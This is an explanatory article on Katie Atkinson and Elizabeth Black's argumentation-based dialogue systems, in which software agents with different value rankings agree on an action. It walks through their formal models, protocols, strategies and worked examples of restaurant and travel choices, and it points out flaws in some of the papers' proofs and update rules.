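# Katie Atkinson and Elizabeth Black on dialogues for agreeing what to do

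## How a program can argue about what to do

In computer science, an agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, usually on behalf of a person or an organisation. Two agents often have to agree on one action. Even if they share a goal, they may disagree about how to achieve it, because each has information the other lacks and they give different priorities to the interests an action can serve, such as cost, health or safety. A designer could combine all their information, impose one ranking of those interests and compute the answer. Alternatively, the designer could let the agents argue. One proposes an action and gives a reason, and the other agrees or objects. They stop when both can accept the same action or when they have nothing more to add.

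Elizabeth Black is a computer scientist who has worked on dialogues between agents at Oxford, Utrecht and King's College London. Katie Atkinson is a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, where she wrote her doctoral thesis, *What Should We Do?* (2005), about how programs can represent persuasive arguments about action. Together they published three papers on dialogues about what to do. In *Dialogues that account for different perspectives in collaborative argumentation* (2009), specialists pool their arguments to make a single decision. In *Agreeing what to do* (2010), two agents with different priorities agree on an action. In *Choosing persuasive arguments for action* (2011), an agent chooses its arguments by guessing what matters to the other agent. The 2009 paper introduced the model of actions and values that all three use, and the exact rules for when one argument conflicts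 with another followed in 2010.

### Kinds of dialogue

In 1995 the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues by the situation they start from, the aim of the exchange and the aims of each participant. They arrived at six types, which Cogan, Parsons and McBurney summarise in *What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?* (2005). In an inquiry, the participants look together for an answer that none of them has. In a persuasion dialogue, one party tries to bring another round to a view. In a deliberation dialogue, they work out together what to do. (The other three are information-seeking, negotiation over something scarce, and the plain quarrel.)

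Walton, Atkinson and colleagues reproduce a key for telling types of dialogue apart in *Argumentation in the Framework of Deliberation Dialogue*. If the parties start from a conflict and want to resolve it, the dialogue is persuasion. If they share a problem but have no conflict, it is inquiry when the problem is theoretical and deliberation when it is practical.

Real conversations are less tidy than the key suggests. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues*, a 2013 paper by Atkinson, Trevor Bench-Capon and Walton, describes three diners choosing a restaurant twice, with the same tastes and the same kinds of remark each time. They go to the Thai restaurant when one diner sets out to persuade the others to go there, but choose the Italian when nobody starts out committed to a choice and they settle on criteria as they talk. The paper attributes the difference to whose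 preferences count. A persuader has to satisfy the preferences of the person being persuaded, while people who deliberate look for what is best for the group, which means forming a collective preference.

By that standard, Black and Atkinson's dialogues are a mixed case. The agents share a goal and want agreement, as in deliberation, but each judges proposals only by its own ranking, and no one constructs a joint ranking. Walton and colleagues also expect people who deliberate to be willing to share their preferences and information, whereas Black and Atkinson consider it an advantage of their system that agents needn't pool their knowledge or combine their preferences. They still call it deliberation, but the label matters less than how they define success. A dialogue succeeds if it finds an action each agent can accept for its own reasons, which may not be the best action for the two of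 them.

### The form of an argument for action

Reasoning about action differs from reasoning about facts. In an old textbook example, I have to be in London at 4.15 and the 2.30 train gets me there by then, so I'll take the 2.30. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, point out that a sensible person can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. There may be another way to get there, the trip may rule out something better, or its side effects may be bad enough that the goal isn't worth pursuing. Two people with the same complete information should reach the same beliefs, but they can rationally choose different goals.

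Walton's remedy was to treat such an argument as a presumption, which stands until somebody raises a good objection. An argument scheme is a template for what the argument must contain, and it comes with a list of critical questions that raise the standard objections. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, use a scheme with five slots: in the present circumstances, we should do this action, which will bring about new circumstances, which will achieve a goal, which will promote a value. A value here is a social interest, such as friendship or cost, and is the reason for wanting the goal.

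New circumstances, goal and value are kept apart because each opens a proposal to a different challenge. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney imagine someone in Liverpool who proposes to catch the 1.30 train because a friend is about to leave London for Australia. If the point is to be in London by half past four (the new circumstances), the person could drive instead. If the point is to see the friend (the goal), they could meet at Heathrow. If the point is friendship (the value), a phone call and an apology might do.

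The full list has sixteen critical questions, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon divide them among three stages of reasoning. Eight concern how to describe the problem, one concerns what the current situation is, and seven concern which action to choose. Black and Atkinson assume that the agents have finished the first two stages correctly and have no quarrel left about them. Of the remaining seven they drop question 5, on other ways of producing the same consequences, and question 11, on other actions that this one would rule out, because the agents only want to agree on some way of reaching a fixed goal. That leaves five:

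- Question 6: is there another way to achieve the same goal?
- Question 7: is there another way to promote the same value?
- Question 8: does the action have a side effect that demotes the very value it is supposed to promote?
- Question 9: does it have a side effect that demotes a different value?
- Question 10: does it also promote some other value?

The assumption is a large one. Much human argument about what to do is about whether the plan would work at all, and agents built this way never argue about that. They can have different information, but they don't dispute each other's.

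### From a private model to a four-part argument

An agent needs a model from which to build arguments automatically. Atkinson and Bench-Capon added values to a structure that Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek had designed for groups of agents acting jointly. Black and Atkinson reduced the result to what a single agent knows and called it a value-based transition system. Each agent has its own system, which may differ from those of other agents.

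Formally it has nine parts. Suppose an agent has to get its owner to a meeting in another city. The first three parts are a finite set of states (at home, arrived by train, arrived by car), an initial state from that set, and a finite set of actions (take the train, take the car). One function lists the states in which each action is possible, and another gives the state that results from doing an action in a given state. The next two parts are a set of basic statements, such as "the owner is at the meeting", and a function that records which of them are true in each state. The last two are a set of values and a valuation function that labels each change of state as promoting (+), demoting (−) or leaving alone (=) each value.

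An argument is then a list of four things, ⟨action, goal, value, sign⟩. The agent can construct it if doing the action in the initial state leads to a state where the goal is true, and if that change of state promotes the value (sign +) or demotes it (sign −). A positive argument (+) is a reason for the action, and a negative argument (−) is a reason against it. The list omits the scheme's old and new circumstances because the agent's model already determines them.

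Under this definition, even a negative argument must concern an action that would achieve the goal, so agents don't argue against actions that would fail anyway. Each argument covers one action from the initial state, not a plan of several steps. The valuation has no degrees, so an action that saves a pound and one that saves a thousand both get the same plus for cost.

### When arguments conflict

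The agent now has arguments for and against, and needs to know which of them hold up. The standard tool for this comes from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Dung ignored the content of arguments and represented only a set of arguments and which of them attack which. Roughly, whoever has the last word wins. In Dung's example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. One complains that the other's government doesn't recognise his, and the other replies that the refusal is mutual. These two arguments attack each other, so neither wins yet. Then the first speaker adds that the other's government is a terrorist one, which would justify refusing recognition. This attacks the reply, and nobody answers it, so the original complaint stands.

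Dung's definitions make this exact. A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if the set attacks everything that attacks the argument. A conflict-free set is admissible if all its members are acceptable with respect to it, and an admissible set is a preferred extension if no larger admissible set contains it. A preferred extension is roughly a complete position that a reasonable person could hold. Before the last remark in the example, there were two preferred extensions, one for each side, and the framework gives no basis for choosing between them. After that remark, the only preferred extension contains both of the first speaker's arguments.

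Disputes about action often get stuck in that way. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), Bench-Capon gives the example of one side that wants to raise taxes to promote equality and another that wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides accept that each policy would have its claimed effect and that both effects are good. They disagree only about which matters more. Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation framework therefore attaches a value to every argument and adds audiences. In Black and Atkinson's papers, an audience is one agent's strict ranking of the values. An argument defeats the one it attacks unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher, in which case the attack fails. Once the failed attacks are removed, Dung's definitions apply to the remaining arguments and attacks.

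Bench-Capon left open where the attacks come from. Black and Atkinson derive them from the critical questions, and only between arguments that share a goal:

- A negative argument attacks every positive argument for the same action (questions 8 and 9). The attack runs one way only.
- Two positive arguments for the same action attack each other if they promote different values (question 10).
- Two positive arguments for different actions attack each other, whatever values they promote (questions 6 and 7).

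A one-way attack succeeds unless the attacked argument's value ranks higher, so a negative argument defeats the argument it attacks when their values rank equally. In a mutual attack, an argument defeats the other only if its value ranks higher. Arguments for two different actions that promote the same value therefore don't defeat each other, and both can be acceptable. An argument is acceptable if it belongs to at least one preferred extension. An action is agreeable to an agent if at least one positive argument for it is acceptable, given the arguments the agent has at that point.

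Two reasons for the same action can attack each other, which seems odd at first. Atkinson and Bench-Capon had already remarked that question 10 challenges the justification and not the action. Black and Atkinson keep it as an attack because an agent may accept an action for one reason and not for another, and because its choice of reason is a clue to how it ranks its values. The rule doesn't change which actions are agreeable, because if the best surviving reason for an action defeats a weaker reason for the same action, the best reason still supports it.

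### Working out the agreeable actions

Checking whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension is hard in general. For Dung's frameworks the problem is NP-complete, which puts it among problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast general method. The attack conditions of 2010 make it easy, because nothing ever attacks a negative argument. Every negative argument is therefore acceptable, and a positive argument that one of them defeats is beyond rescue. This gives a shortcut that anyone can do by hand:

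1. Strike out each positive argument that faces a negative argument against the same action whose value ranks at least as high.
2. Among the positive arguments that survive, find the highest-ranked value. The actions that these arguments support on the strength of that value are the agreeable ones.

An argument removed in step 1 may rank above all the remaining arguments and so defeat them. They still stand, because the negative argument that defeats it also defends them. Among the remaining arguments, the highest-ranked value beats every other. Black and Atkinson call this the winning value, and they prove in the technical report behind the 2011 paper that an agent never has more than one for a given goal. The agent has none if every positive argument is removed in step 1.

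For the earlier trip to the meeting, the train promotes cost, and the car promotes speed but demotes safety. This gives three arguments: ⟨train, meeting, cost, +⟩, ⟨car, meeting, speed, +⟩ and ⟨car, meeting, safety, −⟩.

If an agent ranks speed first, then safety, then cost, the safety argument's attack on the speed argument fails because speed ranks higher. The speed argument then defeats the cost argument, so the car is agreeable. The agent still accepts the argument that the car is less safe, but that argument isn't enough to rule the car out.

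If the agent instead ranks safety first, speed second and cost third, the safety argument defeats the only argument for the car. That leaves only the argument for the train, so the train is agreeable and cost is the winning value, even though this agent ranks cost last. The three values can be ranked in six ways, and the car is agreeable only in the two that put speed first.

The system does not add reasons together. If the train gains two more positive arguments, for comfort and for health, an agent that puts speed first will still choose the car, and no number of arguments from lesser values would change that. Many people would want their own travel decisions made differently. Black and Atkinson acknowledge that a way of accumulating reasons might seem desirable, but set it aside as an unsolved problem.

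Which actions an agent finds agreeable also depends on the arguments it has heard. Suppose the agent that puts safety first has a companion who argues that the train demotes safety because the walk from the station is unlit. Both positive arguments are now defeated, and the agent has no agreeable action left. If the companion had instead argued that the train promotes safety, the train would have stayed agreeable, but on grounds of safety instead of cost.

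## From pooling expertise to agreeing despite different priorities, 2009 to 2010

An agent can change its mind about an action whenever it hears a new argument, so the result of a dialogue may depend on which arguments the agents put forward. In 2009 Black and Atkinson dealt with this by having the agents put forward all their arguments.

### Specialists who pool their arguments

The 2009 system is for a group of cooperative agents with different expertise, one of which needs a decision. That agent opens the dialogue by naming a goal. An agent's arguments start from the current state of the world, so each specialist first opens an inquiry, a smaller dialogue inside the main one, where the others contribute what they know about the facts it needs. It then asserts every relevant argument it has, for or against any action. When nobody has anything to add, the system reaches a decision by weighing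 all the arguments using a single ranking of values shared by the group.

The paper's example is a patient at risk of blood clots, who could have aspirin, clopidogrel or streptokinase. The case comes from Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Argumentation for Decision Support* (2006), where one central agent did all the arguing and the other components were databases that it queried. (They make no claim that the medicine is accurate.) Any of the three drugs would prevent clots, so each has a positive argument from efficacy. Each also faces an objection:

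- Aspirin demotes safety, because the patient has a history of gastritis and the drug's acidity could cause an ulcer.
- Clopidogrel demotes cost, because it would exceed the budget.
- Streptokinase demotes efficacy, because the patient is 72 and the drug has only a 30% chance of working at that age, when the required threshold is 75%.

The shortcut for finding agreeable actions gives the answer for any ranking of the values. Streptokinase is ruled out under every ranking because the objection to it has the same value as the argument for it. If safety ranks first, efficacy second and cost last, the safety objection removes aspirin, but the cost objection is too weak to remove clopidogrel, so the patient gets clopidogrel. None of the other five rankings selects clopidogrel alone. Two allow either aspirin or clopidogrel, one selects aspirin, and the two that put efficacy last leave no acceptable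 drug.

In Black and Atkinson's version, a treatment agent, a cost agent and an efficacy agent do the arguing themselves. They need to inquire first because the cost agent, for example, must establish how much money is left before it can argue about whether a drug is affordable. In the example, 695 of a budget of 750 has already been spent, leaving 55. Once the agents have settled the facts and put forward their arguments, they use the shared ranking to choose clopidogrel.

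The system guarantees that the dialogue ends and that the agents assert all the relevant arguments before it does. Both guarantees follow from how the agents choose their moves. An agent prefers opening an inquiry to asserting an argument, and prefers asserting an argument to closing. It can't repeat an argument already on record, and the dialogue closes only when all the agents make a close move one after another. Since there are finitely many arguments, the agents eventually run out, and none of them stops before then.

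This makes it hard for an agent to manipulate the system by choosing what to say first. It also means the dialogue has very little effect on the outcome. A year later, Black and Atkinson wrote that the agents' combined knowledge determines the outcome in advance, and that "joint inference" would be a better name for the process than "deliberation".

### Filling the gaps in the 2009 system

The 2009 paper builds on the inquiry system that Black and Hunter defined in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*. That system is for two agents, so Black and Atkinson assumed that a suitable version for more agents existed. Where the evidence conflicted, they counted the arguments on each side without considering how good the arguments were. They described the final evaluation only informally.

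Anyone who wanted to run the system had to settle these matters. Riley, Atkinson and colleagues built a working program and wrote the missing inquiry protocol in *An Implemented Dialogue System for Inquiry and Persuasion* (2011). An agent starts by listing the facts it needs. The others assert any fact on the list, and any rule that would establish one. If a rule has conditions, the agents also look for facts and further rules that bear on them. Once the public record contains everything needed to derive a conclusion, an agent asserts the complete argument for it. The program treats a fact that nobody can support as false.

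Riley and colleagues' program handles conflicting evidence more crudely than by counting the arguments on each side. If one argument supports a claim and another supports its negation, the program accepts the claim and ignores the negation. They attribute this to lack of time and say that the right rule depends on the application. Following the majority might be enough in some settings, while a single argument might be enough to establish a safety-critical fact.

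The program also handles fourteen of the critical questions, up from three in the 2009 system, including whether an action is possible and whether it would have the claimed consequences. Agents can therefore dispute whether a plan would work, which they can't do in Black and Atkinson's later systems. But Riley and colleagues found that one misinformed agent can defeat every proposal, because they give some of these factual objections a special value, truth, which outranks all the others.

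Another problem is that the agents can end up with a plan for meeting a goal even though an objection that nothing can meet it stands undefeated. In Atkinson and Black's own example, a student union, a university staff union and the government discuss how to keep education spending on budget. The staff union objects that the students' proposal, a graduate tax, isn't possible, and that nothing can keep spending on budget. The program still recommends raising tuition fees. By its definitions, the second objection defeats only arguments that mention the budget goal, and the government has another argument for higher fees that mentions only national economic security.

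All of this still relies on a single ranking of values. That is reasonable when one party is entitled to decide, as a doctor may be after consulting specialists, but less so when the parties are equals.

### Two rankings and an explicit agreement

The 2010 paper starts with an example in which colleagues at a conference want to have dinner together. One suggests a French restaurant in the town centre, and others may object that it's expensive or a taxi ride away. They all want to agree on something, but nobody's priorities take precedence. Black and Atkinson reduce the group to two agents, each with its own ranking of priorities, and require both to accept the action.

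There is no longer a neutral way to compute the best action, because "best" depends on whose ranking applies. The agents therefore need a way to say yes. The 2010 system has four moves:

- *Open* starts a dialogue about how to achieve a named goal.
- *Assert* puts forward one argument, positive or negative.
- *Agree* accepts a named action.
- *Close* signals that the agent wants to end the dialogue.

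The agents take turns making one move each. The dialogue succeeds after two agree moves in a row for the same action, and fails after two close moves in a row.

Under the protocol, an agent may assert any argument about the goal that neither agent has yet asserted, and it may always close. It may agree to an action if the other agent has just agreed to it or has at some point proposed it by asserting a positive argument for it. In the second case, an agent that has already agreed to the action may agree to it again only if it has asserted a new argument since then. Otherwise it could go on agreeing to an action that the other agent keeps refusing, without giving that agent any reason to reconsider.

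These rules refer only to what the agents have said in the dialogue, so an outsider could check that both are following them. Choosing among the legal moves is the job of the strategy, which also uses the agent's private arguments and ranking. It takes the first of these options that is available:

1. Agree to an action that the agent finds agreeable.
2. Propose, by asserting a positive argument for an action that the agent finds agreeable.
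3. Attack, by asserting a negative argument against an action that either agent has proposed and that this agent doesn't find agreeable.
4. Close.

Given what it has heard so far, an agent has no reason to hold out for its own proposal instead of putting agreement first. All the actions it finds agreeable at a given moment promote the same winning value, and the model has no degrees of promotion.

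When several arguments qualify under the strategy, Black and Atkinson leave open which one to assert. In the simplest version, the choice is arbitrary.

### Choosing a restaurant

In the paper's worked example, two agents have to choose between an Italian and a Chinese restaurant, and they rank four values differently. Agent 1 ranks distance first, then its own enjoyment, then cost, then agent 2's enjoyment. Agent 2 ranks cost first, then its own enjoyment, then agent 1's enjoyment, then distance.

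They also start with different arguments. Agent 1 has three arguments for the Italian restaurant (it is nearby, it is cheap, and Agent 1 would enjoy it) and one against the Chinese restaurant (Agent 1 wouldn't enjoy it). Agent 2 has two arguments for the Chinese restaurant (it is cheap, and Agent 2 would enjoy it) and one against the Italian (Agent 2 wouldn't enjoy it). The dialogue takes five moves.

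1. Agent 1 opens the dialogue with the goal of going out for dinner.
2. Agent 2 finds only the Chinese restaurant agreeable. It has two arguments to choose from and asserts that the Chinese is cheap.
3. This doesn't persuade agent 1, which ranks its own enjoyment above cost, so its objection to the Chinese defeats the new argument. It still finds the Italian agreeable because of the distance. It could assert any of its three arguments, and it happens to assert that the Italian is cheap.
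4. For agent 2, this changes the picture. It has an objection to the Italian on grounds of enjoyment, but it ranks cost higher, so the objection fails. Both restaurants now promote its top value and both are agreeable. Since agreeing comes first in the strategy, it agrees to the Italian.
5. Agent 1 still finds the Italian agreeable and agrees too.

Agent 1 accepts the Italian because it's near, and agent 2 accepts it because it's cheap. Neither has seen the other's ranking or changed its own. Agent 1 persuaded agent 2 with a reason other than agent 1's main one, although in this version of the system that was luck.

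The dialogue would have taken longer if agent 1 had happened to begin with distance, which agent 2 ranks last. Agent 2's objection would have defeated that argument, and agent 2 would then have asserted that it would enjoy the Chinese restaurant. If agent 1 had next mentioned its own enjoyment, agent 2 would have voiced its objection to the Italian. Agent 1 would have had only cost left to assert, and the two agree moves would have followed, making nine moves in all. In this example every order of arguments leads to the Italian restaurant, because agent 1 can't close while it still has an argument for an action it finds agreeable.

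### Why the three results hold

Black and Atkinson establish three general results about dialogues in which both agents follow this strategy.

The first is that every dialogue ends. Each agent has finitely many actions and values, so it can construct only finitely many arguments, and neither agent may repeat an argument that either has asserted. The limit on repeated agreement also keeps the number of agree moves finite. If the agents don't reach agreement, they can eventually only close the dialogue.

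The second is that any action they agree on is agreeable to both of them at that point. The strategy allows an agent to agree only to an action it finds agreeable, and the two final agree moves are consecutive. The first agent receives no new argument between them, so the action is still agreeable to it when the second agent accepts.

The words "at that point" matter because agents can reach agreement before they have stated all the relevant arguments. In the five-move dialogue, agent 2 never mentions that it wouldn't enjoy the Italian restaurant. This makes no difference to agent 1, which ranks agent 2's enjoyment last. If agent 1 instead ranked agent 2's enjoyment first and kept its other values in the same order, the same five moves would still be possible. They would take the pair to a restaurant that agent 2 won't enjoy, even though agent 1 cares most about agent 2's enjoyment. Agent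 2 wouldn't have lied, but its strategy has it object only to actions it doesn't find agreeable, so it doesn't mention a drawback that it has already discounted by its own ranking.

The third result is that if some action is agreeable to both agents when the dialogue ends, they will have agreed on an action. The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that both agents close the dialogue although they find the same action agreeable. An agent closes only when it has no arguments left to propose, so one of them, say agent 1, must already have asserted a positive argument for that action. Agent 2 could then have agreed to the action, which its strategy prefers to closing. Only the limit on repetition could have stopped it, and that applies if agent 2 had agreed to the action before and had asserted nothing since. But then agent 1 has heard nothing new since that earlier agreement,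 so it must have found the action agreeable at that point too, and its strategy would have made it agree immediately. The dialogue would already have ended in success, which contradicts the assumption.

This result covers only what the agents find agreeable after the arguments they have exchanged. Black and Atkinson would have liked a stronger result, that the agents always agree if their pooled arguments make some action agreeable to both, but a badly chosen argument can prevent agreement.

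### When each agent prefers its own value

Sometimes no choice of arguments would lead to agreement. In Black and Atkinson's simplest case, two agents have one argument each. Agent 1 can argue only for action 1, which promotes value 1, and agent 2 only for action 2, which promotes value 2. Each ranks its own value above the other's. After agent 1 opens the dialogue, each agent asserts its argument and finds the other's weaker. Neither has an objection to raise or another proposal to make, so they close the dialogue without an agreement, even though both want one and have shared everything relevant.

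For cases where the agents must reach an agreement, Black and Atkinson propose a further kind of dialogue, which could run inside the first. In it the agents would discuss their rankings and offer to change them. Suppose there is also a value 3, and agent 1 ranks the values 1, 2, 3 while agent 2 ranks them 3, 2, 1. If each agent swaps its first and second choices, the rankings become 2, 1, 3 and 2, 3, 1. Both agents now rank value 2 first, so an action that promotes it would be agreeable to both unless there is an argument that the action also demotes value 2.

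The swap is unfair to agent 1 when applied to the impasse above. Agent 2 already wanted action 2, because it ranked value 2 above value 1. After the swap both agents accept action 2. Agent 1 has given up its proposal, and agent 2 has given up only the priority of value 3, which neither action promotes. A fair version would have to consider what each agent loses in the choice at hand by changing its ranking. It would also give agents a motive to misstate their rankings, so that they could make concessions without losing anything. It would therefore depend more than the basic system does on Black and Atkinson's assumption that agents don't mislead one another.

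The compromise dialogue was a plan for future work, and the 2010 paper contains no protocol for it. Murphy, Black and Luck (2016), in *Arguing from similar positions*, still used a version of the system in which agents can't argue about their preferences. They expect that allowing such arguments might lead to agreement more often, but they also see reasons to leave them out. A person may need to follow the dialogue, and an agent that has to act quickly may not have the computing resources for a more complex one.

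## Choosing arguments by what the other agent cares about, 2011

The compromise dialogue was an idea for cases where no choice of arguments could bring agreement. In other cases, the agents could agree but don't, because one of them picks the wrong argument. In the 2010 paper, Black and Atkinson give an example with one action and four values.

Agent 1 has one argument for the action, because it promotes value 2, and one against it, because it demotes value 1. Agent 2 has two arguments for the action, one from value 3 and one from value 4. Agent 1 ranks the values 3, 1, 4, 2, and agent 2 ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. After agent 1 opens the dialogue, agent 2 finds the action agreeable and has to pick one of its two arguments.

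Suppose agent 2 chooses to argue from value 4. Agent 1 ranks value 1 higher, so it isn't persuaded and states its objection. Agent 2 also ranks value 1 above both of the values it could argue from, so the objection defeats both its arguments. Agent 2 no longer finds the action agreeable, and the agents close the dialogue.

If agent 2 picks value 3 instead, agent 1 agrees at once because it ranks value 3 first. Agent 2 hasn't heard the objection, so it agrees too. They would still agree if all four arguments were pooled, because agent 1 would accept the action for value 3 and agent 2 would accept it for value 2.

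When the dialogue fails, each agent still holds the one argument that would have persuaded the other. Neither can use it, because the strategy lets an agent argue for an action only while it finds that action agreeable. The bad choice in the paper is arbitrary, but agent 2 also ranks value 4 as the higher of the two values, so an agent that argued from whatever mattered most to itself would make the same mistake every time. The agent in *Choosing persuasive arguments for action* instead guesses what matters to the other agent.

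### What the agent has to guess

Black and Atkinson have the agent guess the other agent's winning value, the single value behind every positive argument that the other agent accepts. Guessing the other agent's top-ranked value can be useless, because an agent that ranks safety first won't accept any action on grounds of safety if none of the actions promotes safety.

An agent's winning value can change as it hears new arguments. The proponent tries to guess the winning value the recipient would have if the agents pooled all their arguments. Neither agent can calculate it, because it depends on the other's private arguments and ranking. In the failed dialogue, it is value 3 for agent 1 and value 2 for agent 2.

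### Scores for another agent's values

The proponent's guess is a recipient model, which gives each value a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the proponent believes more strongly that this is the recipient's winning value. The scores aren't probabilities, since at most one value can win but the scores in the paper's main example add up to 3.5. Each agent keeps its own model of the other.

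The order of preference among moves is the same as in 2010. The agent uses the model only when several arguments qualify for the same kind of move. It then asserts the argument whose value scores highest, or any one of those tied for highest.

Black and Atkinson suggest three ways to set the initial scores. The agent could give every value 0.5, use what it learned in past dealings with the recipient, or, in a highly cooperative setting, assume that the recipient's priorities resemble its own. In the failed dialogue, only knowledge of agent 1 would reliably help agent 2, because equal scores would leave its choice to chance and copying its own ranking would make it pick value 4 and fail.

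The agent uses the same scores to choose between objections, but they suit that purpose less well. If the recipient ranks safety first but no action promotes safety, safety isn't its winning value, and an accurate model would give it a low score. An objection based on safety would still be the most damaging.

Black and Atkinson knew of no earlier work on modelling another agent's values. They cite systems that fitted arguments to a recipient's desires or personality, but those systems produced a one-sided case with no dialogue. The closest precedent they mention is a dialogue system that Oren and Norman published in 2009, in which an agent chooses its arguments using a model of its opponent's goals and beliefs.

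### When a correct guess is enough

Black and Atkinson first give a result that holds however the agents choose their arguments. If the agents' pooled arguments would make some action agreeable to both, and one of them still finds that action agreeable at the end, the dialogue ends in agreement.

To see why, suppose the proponent still finds the action agreeable when both agents close the dialogue. It must have stated every argument it has for that action, so the recipient knows them all. The recipient could still disagree only because it has a better reason to choose a rival action. But that reason fails once the agents' arguments are pooled, so the proponent must have an objection to the rival action, and it must state that objection before it can close.

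The main result, Proposition 2, replaces "at the end" with "at some point" and adds a correct model. It has these conditions:

- Both agents follow the strategy until the dialogue ends.
- Some action *a* is agreeable to both agents given their pooled arguments.
- The value *v* is the recipient's winning value given their pooled arguments.
- The proponent's model gives *v* a score of 1 and gives no other value a score of 1.
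- At some point in the dialogue, the proponent finds *a* agreeable given what it knows then.

According to the proposition, the dialogue then ends in agreement, even if only one agent has a correct model. The agreement doesn't have to be on *a*, and can even be on an action that both would reject if they pooled their arguments.

The last condition means that if neither agent finds any action agreeable at the start, neither may propose one, so there is nothing to object to. They close the dialogue immediately, whatever their models contain and however good their pooled arguments would have been.

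In the technical report, Black and Atkinson prove the proposition by supposing that the dialogue fails. By the earlier result, neither agent finds *a* agreeable at the end, so the recipient must have said something that made the proponent stop finding it agreeable. If the recipient argued for another action that the proponent now prefers, both find that action agreeable and would have agreed on it. If the recipient objected to *a*, it must have preferred some rival action and proposed that action first. But *v* wins once the arguments are pooled, so the proponent must have an objection that rules out the rival for the recipient. The proponent would have stated that objection before closing, which contradicts the recipient's preference for the rival.

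This argument wrongly assumes that a proponent with a correct model will have told the recipient that *a* promotes *v*. The strategy puts agreeing ahead of asserting, so a proponent can agree to *a* without ever giving its best reason. The following case, built from the paper's definitions, meets all five conditions and still ends in failure.

The proponent knows that the train is cheap but uncomfortable, and that the car is fast. It ranks the environment first, then safety, speed, cost, scenery and comfort. The recipient knows that the train is scenic and good for the environment, and that both the train and the car demote safety. It ranks cost first, then comfort, scenery, the environment, safety and speed. If they pooled their arguments, both would accept the train, the proponent because it is good for the environment and the recipient because it is cheap. The proponent's model of what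 the recipient cares about is right about cost.

1. The recipient opens the dialogue.
2. The proponent argues for the car because it's fast.
3. The recipient ranks safety above speed, so it rejects the car. It argues for the train because it's scenic.
4. The proponent still prefers the car and objects that the train is uncomfortable.
5. The recipient ranks comfort above both scenery and the environment, so it now has no agreeable action. It objects that the car is unsafe.
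6. The proponent gives up on the car. The train is now agreeable to it because of the cost, and since the recipient has already proposed the train, the proponent simply agrees.
7. The recipient still hasn't heard that the train is cheap. It objects that the train is unsafe.

That objection rules out the train for the proponent too, and both agents close the dialogue. If the proponent had mentioned the cost at move 6, the recipient would have agreed. The proposition needs only one more condition for its conclusion to follow, which is that the recipient knows by the end that *a* promotes *v*.

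### Learning from a refusal

Since the guarantee depends on a correct model, Black and Atkinson also give the agent a way to improve its model during the dialogue. The agent updates a score when it has argued for an action by appealing to a value and the recipient doesn't agree in its next move.

The recipient may refuse an action even when the proponent has appealed to the right value. Suppose the proponent recommends an action because it's cheap, and cost is the recipient's winning value. The recipient may still object to this particular action because of another value it ranks at least as high as cost, in which case a different cheap action could persuade it. Or it may currently prefer another action because of a value it ranks higher than cost, and the proponent may have an objection that would rule out that alternative.

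The size of the reduction therefore depends on what the proponent hasn't yet said:

| | Has an unstated objection to some action | Has no unstated objection |
|---|---|---|
| Has another unstated argument for an action from the same value | Subtract 0.1 | Subtract 0.2 |
| Has no other unstated argument for an action from that value | Subtract 0.4 | Set to 0 |

Black and Atkinson treat the numbers as provisional and think experiments could refine them. They give no rule for raising a score, so during a dialogue an agent can only become less confident that it has found the right value.

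The two larger reductions have less effect than their size suggests. In both cases the proponent has already used all its arguments for action from that value, so the lower score can't change what it proposes for the rest of the dialogue. Subtracting 0.4 can still affect which objection it raises. A score of 0 would matter only if the agent carried its scores over to a later dialogue, because by then it has no objections left either.

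### A restaurant or a picnic

In the 2011 paper's worked example, two agents want to do something together on Saturday. Agent 1 ranks company first, then distance, variety and money. Agent 2 ranks them in the opposite order. Agent 1 can argue for a restaurant on grounds of company, and for a picnic on grounds of company, distance (it's nearby) and money (it's cheap). Agent 2 can only object that the restaurant is far away and that a picnic would be nothing new.

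Agent 1 starts with a poor model of agent 2. It scores company at 1, distance at 0.9, and variety and money at 0.8 each.

1. Agent 2 opens the dialogue.
2. Agent 1 finds both activities agreeable because of the company. Company also has the highest score, so it may use that argument for either activity, and it suggests the restaurant.
3. Agent 2 objects that the restaurant is far away.
4. Agent 1 has one more argument from company and no objections of its own, so it lowers company by 0.2, to 0.8. Distance now scores highest, and it argues that the picnic is nearby.
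5. Agent 2 ranks variety above distance and objects that a picnic would be nothing new.
6. Agent 1 argues that the picnic is cheap.
7. Agent 2 ranks money first, so it agrees to the picnic.
8. Agent 1 agrees too.

In the paper, the score for distance falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after move 5, which doesn't match the paper's own update rule. Agent 1 has just used its only argument from distance and has no objections, so the score should fall to 0. The error doesn't affect the next move, since agent 1 has nothing left to put forward about distance.

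Because company and money tie at 0.8, the selection rule also allows agent 1 to argue for the picnic on grounds of company instead of money at move 6. Agent 2 would refuse and, having already stated both its objections, would close. Agent 1 would then use its last argument, money, and the agents would agree on the picnic after ten moves instead of eight.

Every order of arguments leads to the picnic. Agent 1 ranks company above both distance and variety, so neither of agent 2's objections dissuades it, and it can keep trying reasons until one works. A better model would only have shortened the dialogue, to four moves if agent 1 had started with money.

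In the failed dialogue from 2010, however, the first refusal comes with an objection that also persuades agent 2 to drop the action. Agent 2 can lower its score for value 4, but it's too late to try value 3. Learning from refusals helps an agent only if it still wants the action after hearing why the other agent refused, and if it doesn't, its first guess has to be right.

### When a score of 0 is wrong

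Black and Atkinson present a score of 0 as a certainty. They say that if the proponent has no more arguments for action from a value and no more objections, that value can't be the recipient's winning value, but their definitions allow a simple counterexample.

Suppose the proponent knows only that the train is cheap. The recipient knows that the bus is cheap and that the train is unsafe, and it ranks safety above cost. When the proponent argues for the train on grounds of cost, the recipient doesn't agree. The proponent has no arguments left, so it sets the score for cost to 0. But cost is the recipient's winning value, because the recipient accepts the bus for being cheap. The reasoning behind the rule covers only the arguments from cost that the proponent has, not those that only the recipient knows.

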